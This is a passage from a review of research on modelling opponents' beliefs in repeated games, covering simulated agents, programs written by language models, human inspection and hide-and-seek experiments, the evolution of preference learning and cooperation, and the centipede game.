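She plays paper, and the agent wins. It then multiplies all its old probabilities by 1 − λ, or 0.4, and adds 0.6 to the probability of the move just played, which is paper in its beliefs about her play and scissors in its beliefs about its own. Because the level 1 prediction was right, its confidence in level 1 rises in the same way, from 0.9 to 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.96. If the prediction had been wrong, confidence would have fallen to 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

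Level 2 also predicted paper, but the agent's confidence in it does not rise. A deeper level gains confidence only if it was right when the levels between it and level 0 were wrong. This makes the agent less likely to overestimate how deeply its opponent reasons.

The levels lead to different moves in the next round. Her record suggests that she will play paper again, so the agent should play scissors. At level 1, the agent reasons that she has just seen it play scissors and will play rock, so it plays paper.

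### What each extra level earned

De Weerd and colleagues mostly matched each agent against an opponent one level below it. Larger gaps gave similar results. The agents began each trial with random beliefs and no confidence in any level above 0. A rock-paper-scissors trial lasted 20 games. The researchers varied the agents' learning speeds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02 and averaged scores over 500 trials for each combination of speeds.

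They also tested three other games. "Elemental" rock-paper-scissors has five moves, each of which beats one move and loses to one. Rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock also has five moves, but each beats two others. In limited bidding, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays each token once over five rounds, and the higher token wins the round. Each limited bidding trial lasted 50 games because it takes longer to learn an opponent's habits.

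| Game | Level 1 against 0 | Level 2 against 1 | Level 3 against 2 | Level 4 against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | Clear advantage | Clear, slightly smaller | Small | None; the faster learner wins |
| Elemental version | Clear advantage | Clear advantage | Small | None; the faster learner wins |
| Lizard-Spock version | Smaller advantage | Loses if it learns slowly, wins if its speed is above 0.7 | Good only against slow learners | Very small, at similar speeds |
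| Limited bidding | Clear advantage | Clear, but smaller | Barely any | None |

Level-3 agents gained little even in the elemental version, which has five moves. That version tests one explanation for their weak results with three moves. When there are only three moves, a level-3 agent's four predictions must overlap, so the extra level might add nothing new.

De Weerd and colleagues trace the problem to the level-2 opponent. Both it and the level-3 agent start out playing at level 0. As their level-1 predictions come true, both begin to play at level 1. Level-2 predictions then start to succeed, and both move up again. The opponent now faces an agent that is also playing at level 2, and none of the opponent's models fit it. The opponent loses confidence in them and goes back to level 0. The level-3 agent responds by playing at level 1, which the opponent can model, so the opponent starts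 climbing again. This constant switching makes the opponent hard to predict, but only as a side effect.

Fast learners were easier to exploit than slow ones. A level-0 player with a high learning speed is sure that her opponent will repeat the last move, so a level-1 agent knows what she will do. A slow learner's beliefs stay close to even, so her move depends on tiny differences that the agent cannot see. When both players learned fast, the level-1 agent won almost every round. In the same match-up, either player lost almost every round if it did not learn at all.

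The agents assume that their opponents learn at the same speed as they do. When this was wrong, it had little effect on their performance in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but it mattered more in limited bidding and in the Lizard-Spock version, where a move has two equally good replies. If a level-0 opponent in the Lizard-Spock version considers only the last round, it rates both replies equally and picks one at random. A level-1 agent that learns more slowly predicts a single best reply and is wrong about half the time, so the opponent gets some of the protection of random play.

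The simulations favour second-order modelling in that the agents predict their opponents by imagining themselves in the same position, and the opponents do run nearly the same procedure. Even so, additional experiments by de Weerd and colleagues suggested that in rock-paper-scissors an agent gains more by remembering its opponent's past behaviour than by modelling the opponent's beliefs. In the more complex bidding game, modelling beliefs brought benefits that memory did not.

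### Programs written by language models

In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs for 1,000-round matches. Their system keeps a pool of programs. In each of 20 steps, it calculates an equilibrium mixture of the programs in the pool and prompts the model to write a new one that beats the mixture. In some versions, the model also revises its program after receiving its score. The researchers tested the final mixtures against 43 programs from the original competitions, including Iocaine Powder and Greenberg.

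| Player | Average score per match | Loss to its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Written programs, revised after seeing the code of the top five opponents | 159.8 | 37.7 |
| Written programs, improved by a large evolutionary search | 50.5 | 25.2 |
| Written programs, with no information about opponents | 135.3 | 614.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, a language model choosing each move itself | 193.2 | 67.2 |
| Contextual regret minimization, an older self-play method | 164.8 | 16.3 |
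| Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning against a growing pool | −108.9 | 423.2 |

The programs written without any information about opponents did well on average, but one opponent beat them by more than 600 points in 1,000 rounds, which shows how badly a predictor can be exploited. The evolutionary search was the safest of the language-model methods, but it earned much less from weak opponents. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs drop out of the equilibrium mixture, so later programs gain little from learning to exploit them.

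Gemma reads the moves so far, predicts how the sequence will continue, and plays whatever beats the opponent's predicted move. More than two thirds of its total score came from six of the 43 opponents, such as one that always plays rock and one that always plays the move that beats its opponent's last one. It lost to Iocaine Powder by 35.6 points a match and to Greenberg by 29.3. These losses are small but probably not due to chance, which would seldom shift a 16-match average by more than about 13 points.

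The best single program Gemini wrote averaged 238.3 points, which would have put it between second and third place in the competition. Like Iocaine Powder, it runs many predictors at once and favors those that have worked. Each of its 32 predictors votes for a move, with its vote weighted by the fifth power of its recent score, so doubling the score multiplies the weight by 32. Twenty-six of them predict the opponent's next move directly from the history of play. The other six predict the program's own next move and assume the opponent will play whatever beats it.

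The most elaborate of these six predictors checks which of the program's own methods is working best against the opponent and assumes the opponent is using the same method against the program. Hennes and colleagues call this a second-order theory of mind, but it only assumes that the opponent predicts the program from its record, which is level 1, and the program has nothing deeper. The researchers did not test the program without the six predictors, so it is unclear how much of its score comes from second-order modelling. They acknowledge that Gemini's training data probably included strategies for this game.

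### When the players want to be understood

Deeper reasoning can backfire when two players want the same outcome. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated a sender and a receiver on a three-by-three grid. Each has a token and a target tile, but only the sender knows both targets. The sender moves first and must finish on its own target. The receiver watches the sender's path and then chooses a tile. Both learn only whether they succeeded.

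The researchers counted how many times each pair failed before succeeding with all 56 combinations of targets. In each cell, the left number is for senders that prefer short paths, and the right number is for senders that prefer short paths through the receiver's target.

| | Level-0 receiver | Level-1 receiver | Level-2 receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level-0 sender** | 771 / 776 | 49 / 7 | 290 / 109 |
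| **Level-1 sender** | 221 / 225 | 139 / 85 | 108 / 13 |
| **Level-2 sender** | 258 / 249 | 52 / 0 | 144 / 0 |

Two level-0 players do worse than random guessing because they draw opposite lessons from a failure. Suppose the sender moves right, up, left and left, and the receiver wrongly chooses tile 6. The sender now expects that path to make the receiver choose tile 6 again, while the receiver concludes that it means any tile except 6.

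A level-1 receiver solves this by asking what the sender now expects of her. She realises that the sender will use the path to mean tile 6 from now on, so the failed attempt still gives them a usable message. With simple short paths, this cuts failures from 771 to 49. But if the sender also moves up to level 1, failures rise to 139, because the sender now expects her to avoid tile 6 just as she has decided to go there. The sender would do better to stop modelling her beliefs and rely on what she did last time. Similarly, two of Mu and colleagues' language-model agents kept failing to coordinate when each predicted the other's action.

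Level 2 is most useful when the sender prefers paths through the receiver's target. A level-1 receiver knows about this preference, but some paths still fit more than one tile. A level-2 sender works out how the receiver will read each path and picks one that fits only the correct tile. This sender never fails with a receiver at level 1 or 2, even when using messages that neither player has used before.

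The advantage lasts only while the players are working out what the messages mean. Once they have a message for every pair of targets, neither can gain by changing its policy alone, and both can rely on what worked before.

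## People in games of inspection and hiding

Programmers designed the programs in those contests to model their opponents' expectations. It is harder to tell whether people do the same, because researchers cannot inspect a person's reasoning as they can a program's code. Psychologists and economists have therefore looked for games in which a player who considers what her opponent expects will choose differently from one who considers only his past moves.

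### The inspection game

One such game pairs an employee, who works or shirks, with an employer, who inspects or does not. Neither sees the other's choice in advance. In the usual story, described in *Spike-based Decision Learning of Nash Equilibria in Two-Player Games*, the employee would rather not work, and the employer sometimes checks on her but has to pay for each inspection. In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026) used a version where the employee earns 50 points if she works and the employer inspects, or if she shirks and he does not. Otherwise she earns nothing, and the employer earns points instead.

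No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the employee always works, the employer stops inspecting. She then does better to shirk, which gives him a reason to inspect again. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose at random with particular probabilities. An employer who inspects half the time at random can't be exploited, like a random player of rock-paper-scissors, because the employee averages 25 points a round whatever she does.

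### Three learning rules

Hsieh and colleagues compared several rules that an employee might use to learn from experience. The simplest is *reinforcement learning*. The employee ignores the employer and tracks what each of her own choices has earned. After each round, she adjusts the value V of the choice she made:

new V = V + η(points earned − V).

The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest round counts. She then favours the choice with the higher value.

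*Fictitious play* tracks the employer's record instead. Let P be the employee's estimate of the chance that he will not inspect, and let n be 1 if he did not inspect in the last round and 0 if he did. Then

new P = P + η(n − P).

Working earns her 50(1 − P) points on average and shirking earns her 50P, so she should work when P is below one half and shirk when it is above. This version gives recent rounds more weight than earlier ones, unlike the original 1951 procedure.

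The *influence rule* adds a term for the effect of the employee's own last choice on what the employer expects:

new P = P + η(n − P) + κ(w − Q).

Here w is 1 if she worked and 0 if she shirked, and Q is her estimate of the probability he gave to her working. If she works when he was unsure she would, he becomes more confident that she will work and less inclined to inspect, so P goes up. If she shirks, P goes down. The weight κ sets the size of this effect. When κ is 0, the rule is the same as fictitious play, which is level-0 reasoning. The influence rule is level 1 because it uses the second-order belief Q.

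A short example shows how the rules differ. Suppose the employee and the employer both use fictitious play with a learning rate of 0.3 and start with estimates of one half. In the first round, neither has any evidence about the other, and she happens to work while he happens to inspect. From then on, he inspects whenever he thinks she is more likely to shirk than to work. The table shows their first five rounds and what each rule would recommend for the sixth. The reinforcement learner's values start at 0, and the influence rule has a κ of 0.4 and assumes, correctly, that the employer is tracking the employee's record.

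| Round | Employee | Employer | Her points | Reinforcement learning (value of working, shirking) | Fictitious play (P) | Influence rule (P) | Best choice next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Works | Inspects | 50 | Work (15, 0) | Work (0.35) | Shirk (0.55) | Shirk |
| 2 | Works | Doesn't inspect | 0 | Work (10.5, 0) | Shirk (0.55) | Shirk (0.83) | Shirk |
| 3 | Shirks | Doesn't inspect | 50 | Shirk (10.5, 15) | Shirk (0.68) | Shirk (0.58) | Shirk |
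| 4 | Shirks | Doesn't inspect | 50 | Shirk (10.5, 25.5) | Shirk (0.78) | Work (0.49) | Work |
| 5 | Shirks | Inspects | 0 | Shirk (10.5, 17.9) | Shirk (0.54) | Work (0.20) | Work |

After round 1, the employer's only move so far is an inspection, so fictitious play recommends that the employee work again. But he has just seen her work and is about to stop inspecting. After round 4, his past moves make shirking look safe, but he has now seen her shirk twice and is about to inspect. Reinforcement learning recommends the right choice in one of the five rounds, fictitious play in two, and the influence rule in all five.

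In round 6, the employee shirks again and the employer catches her, so she ends with 150 points, or 25 a round. Had she followed the influence rule from the start against the same employer, she would have alternated between working and shirking and earned 50 points in every round. He would have stopped inspecting each time she worked and started again each time she shirked. Hsieh and colleagues therefore treat alternation as a sign that a player is considering the opponent's expectations.

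The influence rule assumes an opponent like this employer. Against random inspections, the rule would earn no more than the other two.

### From the scanner to the clinic

The influence rule comes from Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty (2008), in *Neural correlates of mentalizing-related computations during strategic interactions in humans*. They scanned people's brains during the inspection game and compared the activity with the quantities in their model. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain where the two halves meet, tracked what a player would expect given her influence on the opponent. Activity in the posterior superior temporal sulcus tracked the difference between her expected and actual influence. Frith and Frith (2010), in *The social brain*, report that the influence rule explained players' choices better than the two simpler rules did.

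A scan cannot show whether a player needs the active region to play this way. Hill and colleagues (2017), in *A causal account of the brain network computations underlying strategic social behavior*, used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, towards the back of the brain, and found weaker signs of this kind of reasoning in people's choices. Hsieh and colleagues studied the medial prefrontal cortex by having 33 patients with damage there, 16 patients with damage elsewhere and 73 healthy people each play 150 rounds as the employee. The participants believed that their employer was another participant, whom they had met without learning who it was. None of them suspected that they were actually playing a computer program.

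The three groups earned about the same. The data were roughly eight times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did, and κ, the weight on influence, was similar in all three. Patients with medial prefrontal damage took about a quarter of a second longer to choose than healthy participants, apparently because they waited for more evidence before deciding. In a questionnaire afterwards, they also reported trying to influence their opponent. The region active in Hampton and colleagues' scans therefore does not seem necessary for this kind of play.

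Across all 122 participants, those with a higher κ earned more, with a correlation of 0.52, so differences in κ went with about a quarter of the variation in earnings. But the program's design made this correlation likely. Hsieh and colleagues gave it a learning rate of 0.3, a κ of only 0.1 and some randomness, all taken from the average play of people in Hill and colleagues' experiment. The program relied mainly on the participant's past moves, so participants could steer it by managing that record. The researchers say they intended influence play to be the best strategy. The correlation shows that people can profit from second-order modelling when their opponent can be influenced this way, but not how often they will meet such an opponent.

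It is also hard to tell which rule any one person used. Hsieh and colleagues compared the rules with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The influence rule averaged 306.3 per participant, reinforcement learning 307.4 and fictitious play 308.4. For a typical participant, the gap of 1.1 between the first two means the odds favor the influence rule by less than two to one. Such small differences can add up over 122 people, so the influence rule is the best single description of the group. Fictitious play was a marginally better fit for the patients with damage outside the medial prefrontal cortex.

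### Hiders and slot machines

All these participants thought they were facing a person. In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) tested how people play against the same opponents without that belief. In half of the experiment, players were the seeker in a game of hide and seek and guessed whether a hider was behind a wall or a tree. In the other half, they chose between two slot machines, only one of which would pay out on each turn. They had 1.3 seconds to choose and then saw which option was correct.

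In both halves, the players faced the same four computer programs for 60 rounds each. One picked at random but chose one option 65 per cent of the time. The other three reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2 and tried to avoid the option they predicted the player would choose. The laboratory did not allow experimenters to lie, so Devaine and colleagues told players only that they would "play hide and seek against four different players". Groups played in the same room at the same time, so the players assumed they were playing each other.

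The score for each game was the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones. Averaged over the four programs, the 26 players whose results the researchers analysed scored +1.79 in hide and seek and −1.28 at the slot machines. Results varied by program:

| Program | When it was a hider | When it was a pair of slot machines |
|---|---|---|
| Random, favouring one option | Players won | Players won about as much |
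| Level 0 | Players won | Players broke even |
| Level 1 | Players won | Players lost |
| Level 2 | Players broke even | Players lost |

The slot-machine average includes a gain against the random program and a score of roughly zero against level 0, so players must have lost more than 2.5 points a session on average to the level-1 and level-2 programs.

The players' choices changed along with their scores. At the slot machines, they tended to pick whichever option had just paid out and to repeat their last choice. A level-1 program can exploit such habits. In hide and seek they alternated more, and models that include second-order beliefs explained their choices best. Level-2 reasoners were the most common type, about twice as common as level 1, and level 3 was rare. Afterwards, some players said the hiders were "responding to their own choices" but the slot machines followed complicated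 sequences fixed in advance.

In both halves, players could see everything they needed to beat the programs on the screen. Devaine and colleagues calculate that a simple formula using both sides' past moves can predict between 72 and 86 per cent of such a program's choices, so a player could in principle have learned the pattern without thinking about minds. Yet the slot-machine players hardly improved over a session, even though they kept losing. If a player assumes that a machine's sequence is fixed in advance, she has no reason to think her own choices affect it. In terms of the influence rule, she has set κ to 0, and she cannot tell from losing which part of her model is wrong.

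The effect is small, however. A difference of 3.07 points is about one and a half more correct guesses in 60 rounds, and the loss at the slot machines is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The gap between the two halves was largest for the level-1 program and absent for the random one, as the explanation predicts. But when the researchers tested directly whether the gap depended on the program, the result was not significant.

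Another problem is that the slot machines always came second. Devaine and colleagues point out that practice should have made players better by then, but tiredness could have made them worse. They argue that players were not making less effort, because players did just as well against the random program and reacted no more slowly. They also accept that players might have done better at the slot machines if they had been warned that there was a hidden rule.

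Such a warning might be enough, because people seem to think about what an opponent expects even when the opponent isn't human. Ogawa and Kameda (2019), in *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction*, had 30 students play a matching game against a fellow student and two computer programs, and told them which opponent they were facing. A student won 60 yen if both sides chose a star, 20 yen if both chose a diamond, and nothing otherwise. One program chose the star a quarter of the time, whatever the student did. The students were told that the other program would constantly try to predict them. It used both sides' moves and the results from the last six rounds.

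The students played the learning program much as they played a human and treated the fixed program very differently. This was sensible, because the star and the diamond each earned an average of 15 yen against the fixed program (a quarter of 60 and three quarters of 20), so modeling that program could not have raised their average earnings. However, the two programs differed in behavior as well as description, so some of the change in the students' play may have been a reaction to what the programs did rather than to what the students believed about them.

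### Adjusting to an opponent's depth

People who suspect that an opponent is modelling them still have to judge how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking. The influence rule cannot do this, since its κ stays the same throughout a game. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) propose a model in which a player keeps a probability for each level her opponent might be using and updates these probabilities after every round, much like the agents that de Weerd and colleagues simulated. They fitted the model to 553 people in nine versions of rock-paper-scissors, and it explained their choices better than reinforcement learning, fictitious play or the influence rule.

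In some versions, people played programs that stayed at one level for 40 rounds and then sometimes changed level without warning. More than 95 per cent of players adapted to some extent, and about 80 per cent adapted successfully to all three levels. Players scored above chance against every level, but they scored about 6 points fewer per 100 rounds for each level the opponent went up.

Buergi and colleagues number the levels as economists do, starting with a program that tends to repeat its recent moves. A player who beats all three programs therefore reaches their level 3. This is level 2 on the scale used so far, the level that Devaine and colleagues also found most often.

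The proportion is surprisingly high, because only about 20 per cent of people go beyond two steps in games played once without feedback, as Devaine and colleagues note. Feedback may make deep reasoning less necessary. In rock-paper-scissors, the replies repeat after three steps, so a player can beat Buergi and colleagues' level-2 program by copying the move it has played most. A player could discover this by trial and error, without considering what the program predicts. There is some evidence that the players did more than trial and error, since they took slightly longer to choose in rounds where the model estimated that they were reasoning more deeply.

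Buergi and colleagues asked 54 players to rate how human their opponents seemed, and the players gave people and programs similar ratings. Players in the scanner expected a new human opponent after each game, so the experiment does not show whether people would adapt just as well if they thought they were playing a slot machine.

### When the role limits what modelling can earn

How much a player gains by modelling her opponent also depends on her role in the game. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi designed a two-choice game in which both players would earn the same on average in equilibrium. Player 1 should most often make the choice with her largest possible payoff, but Player 2 should make the choice with hers only a third of the time, so she has to resist it.

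Sixty-four people played this game in pairs, for 100 rounds with each of two partners. Player 1 consistently earned more, and only 15 per cent of people in Player 2's role outscored their partner. People in that role made the tempting choice nearly half the time, which Player 1 could exploit. The influence rule fitted most people best in both roles, so those in the weaker role were not simply worse at reasoning. The more strategic players in the weaker role came closer to the equilibrium and narrowed the gap with their partner, but they did not earn significantly more points themselves.

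In another experiment, Griessinger and colleagues had people play against two learning algorithms, one using fictitious play and the other using the influence rule. People in Player 1's role earned more against fictitious play, as one would expect if they were exploiting an opponent that tracked their past choices. Those in Player 2's role earned about the same against both. Similarly, when two algorithms with the same learning rule played each other, Player 1 came out ahead, and Player 2 needed a much more sophisticated rule than its opponent to win.

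Skill at this kind of learning did not predict how well people reasoned in one-off games without feedback. It was correlated with higher scores on reasoning tests, but only among people in Player 1's role. Griessinger and colleagues suggest that players in the other, weaker role have less room to benefit from their ability.

The inspection game is similarly lopsided. In their account, the employee influences the employer more than he influences her. Everyone in Hsieh and colleagues' experiment played the employee. An employer who tried just as hard to manage the employee's expectations would probably have gained less.

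## Populations that keep meeting unfamiliar games

The players in those experiments faced the same game for dozens of rounds, so each could record what the other did in it. When the game is new, no such record exists. But a player may have seen the other player choose in different games, and if those choices revealed the other player's preferences, it can use them to work out what the other player will do in the new game.

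Robalino and Robson (2016), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, asked when evolution would favour players who learn what others want over players who learn each game separately. Their example is vervet monkeys. When two groups fight, a monkey on the losing side sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, and everyone scatters. The monkey may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may once have made the call by accident while losing a fight and repeated it because it worked. Only a monkey that understands the others' fear could use what it knows in a situation it has never been in.

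### Why games outnumber preferences

In the simplest version of the model, the first mover goes left or right, and the second mover sees this and picks one of two outcomes on that side. The four outcomes in each game are drawn at random from a pool that keeps gaining new ones. Players know what each outcome is worth to them but not what it is worth to anyone else. They meet at random in large populations, everyone can see past choices, and strategies that earn more become more common.

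The second mover takes what she prefers, but the first mover's best choice depends on her preferences. Suppose going left will earn it 5 or 1, and going right 4 or 2, depending on what she picks. Left is better only if she prefers the outcome that gives it 5. If her preferences are unrelated to the first mover's payoffs, any rule that uses only those payoffs will choose wrongly in half of such games.

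*Game-by-game learners* use a rule of this kind whenever a game is new. Robalino and Robson generously assume that these learners play perfectly from the second time they see a game. *Preference learners* instead note which of two outcomes the second mover chose, and apply this to any game where the same pair comes up.

With 7 outcomes in the pool there are 21 pairs to learn about and 105 different games, if mirror images count as one game. An eighth outcome adds 7 pairs but doubles the number of games. The gap widens as the pool grows:

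| Outcomes in the pool | Pairs | Games | Pairs added by the next outcome | Games added by the next outcome | Rounds played with this pool (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 105 | 7 | 105 | 49 |
| 20 | 190 | 14,535 | 20 | 3,420 | 400 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 690,900 | 50 | 58,800 | 2,500 |

The last column depends on a parameter α. The population plays about N^α rounds while the pool holds N outcomes, so new outcomes arrive quickly when α is low. Each new outcome adds about N new pairs and a number of new games that grows with N³. Preference learners can therefore keep up if α is above 1, while game-by-game learners fall ever further behind if α is below 3. Robalino and Robson prove that when α is between 1 and 3, players who learn preferences and reply to them optimally eventually make up almost the whole population.

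In general, the condition is 1 < α < A² − 1, where A is the number of options at each turn. Going from two options to three raises the upper limit from 3 to 8. Adding turns makes learning harder for game-by-game learners who move early, because they face more possible continuations, but the lower limit for preference learners stays at 1.

Outside this range the advantage can vanish. Below 1, nobody can keep up, and success depends on what players do when they are ignorant. Above the upper limit, some game-by-game learners have already seen nearly every game they meet and may do just as well as preference learners. A small disadvantage from needing extra brainpower could then make preference learners do worse, although within the range they win even with that disadvantage. Preference learners may also need less memory, since with 50 outcomes they have to remember 1,225 preferences instead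 of 690,900 games. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* makes the similar point that one sophisticated strategy can take fewer resources overall than many simple ones.

In an earlier model by the economist Dale Stahl, smart players could not drive out simple ones who happened to have the right strategy. Robalino and Robson's result differs because no fixed rule keeps being right by chance when the games keep changing.

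The winners in this model don't need second-order beliefs. In a game with three turns, the first mover must interpret the second mover's choice using what she knows about the third, but that is a belief about her view of the third mover rather than of the first. Robalino and Robson say that their players could be philosophical "zombies", which follow the right rule without thinking anything. The large populations also remove a reason for second-order modelling. If the same two players kept meeting, the second mover might sometimes choose against her own preferences to mislead the first, who would then have to consider what she wanted it to conclude.

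### Learning preferences in the laboratory

Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2017), in *Applying “Theory of Mind”*, tested whether people learn this way. They first worked out how many examples a first mover needs to become reliable when the pool has a fixed size, N. The number grows with N⁴ for game-by-game learners, with N² for preference learners, and with N for preference learners who also assume that preferences are consistent. Consistency here means that someone who prefers z to y and y to x will prefer z to x. Doubling the pool multiplies the examples needed by about 16, 4 and 2 respectively.

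In the experiment, 174 students played 90 rounds of the two-turn game with a pool of seven outcomes. Half of the students were first movers. Partners changed at random, and each player saw question marks in place of the other's payoffs. After 15 rounds, the researchers dropped games in which one side was better for the first mover whatever the partner did. After 30 rounds, they also dropped games that a first mover could solve by picking the side with the higher average payoff.

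First movers got better over time. Kimbrough and colleagues estimated how much different kinds of experience raised their chance of choosing correctly:

| What the first mover's own past partners had shown | Gain in correct choices |
|---|---|
| The game was new, but their choices revealed the answer directly | 9 percentage points |
| The game was new, and the answer followed only if preferences were consistent | 4.5 points (weak evidence) |
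| The players had met this exact game before | 5 points |

People therefore carry knowledge of others' preferences into new games, but far less than they could. First movers could also see on the screen what every other pair had done, but they made no detectable use of it. Many kept relying on the average payoff. In the last 60 rounds they chose correctly 69 per cent of the time when the two averages were equal, but only 48 per cent when the wrong choice had the higher average.

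Kimbrough and colleagues also gave the students a questionnaire about autistic traits. Those with few such traits gained 13 points when the answer depended on consistent preferences, while those with many gained nothing. The researchers take this as a sign that learning another player's preferences draws on theory of mind. However, students with few traits also gained more from meeting the same game again (12 points versus 1), which requires no thought about preferences. The questionnaire may therefore have measured a broader difference in how people learn.

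### An agent that asks how others see it

The second movers in these games cared only about their own payoffs. A conditional cooperator is harder to predict, because her choice also depends on what she thinks of the agent. An agent can then gain from knowing both what she wants and how she judges its policy.

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent that does both, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values each option by adding up

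its own payoff + b × the other player's payoff,

where b is the probability it gives to the other player being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. With more players, it adds a term for each. It starts with b at 0.5 and updates it by Bayes' rule. Unlike the agents that receive a similarity score, it has to infer similarity from behaviour.

Suppose players take turns deciding whether to give up 1 point so that the other gets 3. Giving is worth 3b − 1 to a reciprocator, so it gives when b is above one third. Suppose also that a partner has a 0.25 chance of being selfish and a 0.25 chance of being altruistic, and that everyone does the opposite of what they intend 5 per cent of the time. The table shows what a reciprocator should conclude from a partner's first move.

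| Partner's move | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps, moving first | 9% | 86% | 5% |
| Keeps, after the agent kept | 66% | 33% | 2% |
| Gives, moving first | 66% | 2% | 33% |
| Gives, after the agent kept | 9% | 5% | 86% |

The first two rows show the value of a second-order belief. A partner who keeps her point without provocation is probably selfish, but one who keeps it after the agent has kept its own may be a reciprocator who now thinks the agent is selfish. An agent that ignored her beliefs about it would draw the same conclusion in both cases.

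This matters most after an accident. Suppose two reciprocators meet, and the agent keeps its point by mistake. Its partner lowers her b to 9 per cent and keeps her point too. The agent understands why, puts its own b at 66 per cent, and gives. She knows that a reciprocator would do this, so her b returns to 50 per cent and she gives too. Every further exchange earns each of them 2 points. Without the second-order belief, the agent would have judged her selfish, and both would have kept their points from then on. If she is selfish after all, the agent loses 1 point by giving, because she keeps again and its b falls below 10 per cent.

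To judge another player's move, an agent needs to know what she believes about the agent, which depends on what she thinks the agent believes about her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having the agent assume that both players know they have seen the same events. Her belief about the agent is then whatever an outside observer would conclude from those events. The agent can store one set of beliefs for everything the two have seen together, so it doesn't have to work through each level of reasoning separately. In a larger group, it needs a separate set for each combination of witnesses, up to 2ⁿ sets for n players, although one is enough if everybody sees everything.

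### How the reciprocator fared

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in populations of ten, where players tended to copy whoever earned most. No two games were alike, because the number of options, the costs and the benefits varied at random, and some games had a third player. When pairs met for fewer than three games, selfish players did best. When pairs met for three or more, reciprocators were the most common type. With nine games per pair, reciprocators stayed ahead of selfish players until nearly 30 per cent of actions were mistakes.

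Reciprocators could also succeed when no pair met twice, if enough other players were watching. Errors in what players saw hurt reciprocators much more than errors in what players did. Even with everyone watching, selfish players took over once 7.5 per cent of observations were wrong. Observation errors break the assumption behind the agent's shortcut, because players form different beliefs while each thinks the others have seen the same thing.

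The researchers then ran the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they could add well-known fixed strategies that react only to recent moves, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Without the reciprocator, the cooperative fixed strategies broke down once errors exceeded 10 per cent, and unconditional defectors took over. The reciprocator still beat every rival at two to three times that error rate. It was the most common type in nearly all conditions, whether players moved simultaneously or in turn, while the best fixed strategy differed between the two versions. The reciprocator becomes more forgiving as it grows surer of its partner, whereas fixed strategies respond to a defection in the same way however long the players have cooperated.

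Its rivals infer neither what others want nor how others judge them, so the simulations show only the combined benefit of making both inferences. The evidence that inferring others' judgments helps by itself comes from the argument about provoked and unprovoked defections, which applies only when partners judge each other.

The tournament also suited the reciprocator. The reciprocator's initial beliefs covered exactly the types of player competing, so it never met one it had not considered. The selfish players always took the best immediate payoff and never pretended to be reciprocators. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake the reciprocator's signal without cooperating, but a selfish player who planned ahead could cooperate until the last game and then defect.

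Once the reciprocator is sure that a partner is altruistic, it gives her payoff no weight and stops giving to her, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would. In private games it takes a while to become sure, because altruists and reciprocators both start by giving. It learns faster if it can watch other games, because it sees altruists giving to players everyone knows to be selfish.

### Why deep reasoning does not take over

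If modelling other minds is useful, evolution might favour ever deeper reasoning. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, using the centipede game. Two players alternate, each choosing to take or pass. The pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with each pass. Whoever takes gets 80 per cent of the pot and ends the game. If the players pass at all six steps, the pot doubles a final time and the first player gets 80 per cent.

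At the last step, the second player earns 12.8 by taking and 6.4 by passing, so she should take. The first player should therefore take one step earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, so the first player should take at step 1, where the players get 0.4 and 0.1. In experiments, most games end between a third and two thirds of the way through.

In the model, a player with depth k = 0 aims for its own largest payoff without predicting anyone. Deeper players each play the best reply to the depth below, as in the economists' level-k models, so second-order beliefs begin at k = 2. If nobody makes mistakes, two players of equal depth do as follows:

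| Depth of both players | Game ends at step | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 6 | 8 |
| k = 1 | 5 | 4 |
| k = 2 | 4 | 2 |
| k = 3 | 3 | 1 |
| k = 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| k = 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

A lone player who reasons one step deeper than everyone else earns 20 per cent more (for example, 9.6 instead of 8 among players with k = 0). But once the others catch up, average earnings halve. If players made no mistakes, strong selection would push the population towards taking immediately.

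Saponara and colleagues therefore let players make a mistake with probability ε at each step of their reasoning. Some players erred in either direction, while optimists erred only towards expecting the game to last longer and pessimists only towards expecting it to end sooner. The researchers chose two values of ε by fitting the model to two sets of experiments with people.

Second-order beliefs survived in most players only when reasoning was fairly accurate. With ε at about 0.19, optimists with k = 1 took over completely under strong selection. With ε at about 0.06, more than 60 per cent of players were optimists, and k = 2 was the most common depth, at 60 to 68 per cent. Depths of 4 and 5 disappeared, even though deeper reasoning carried no penalty in the model, because each step of reasoning builds on the mistakes in earlier steps. The strategy of taking at once almost never appeared.

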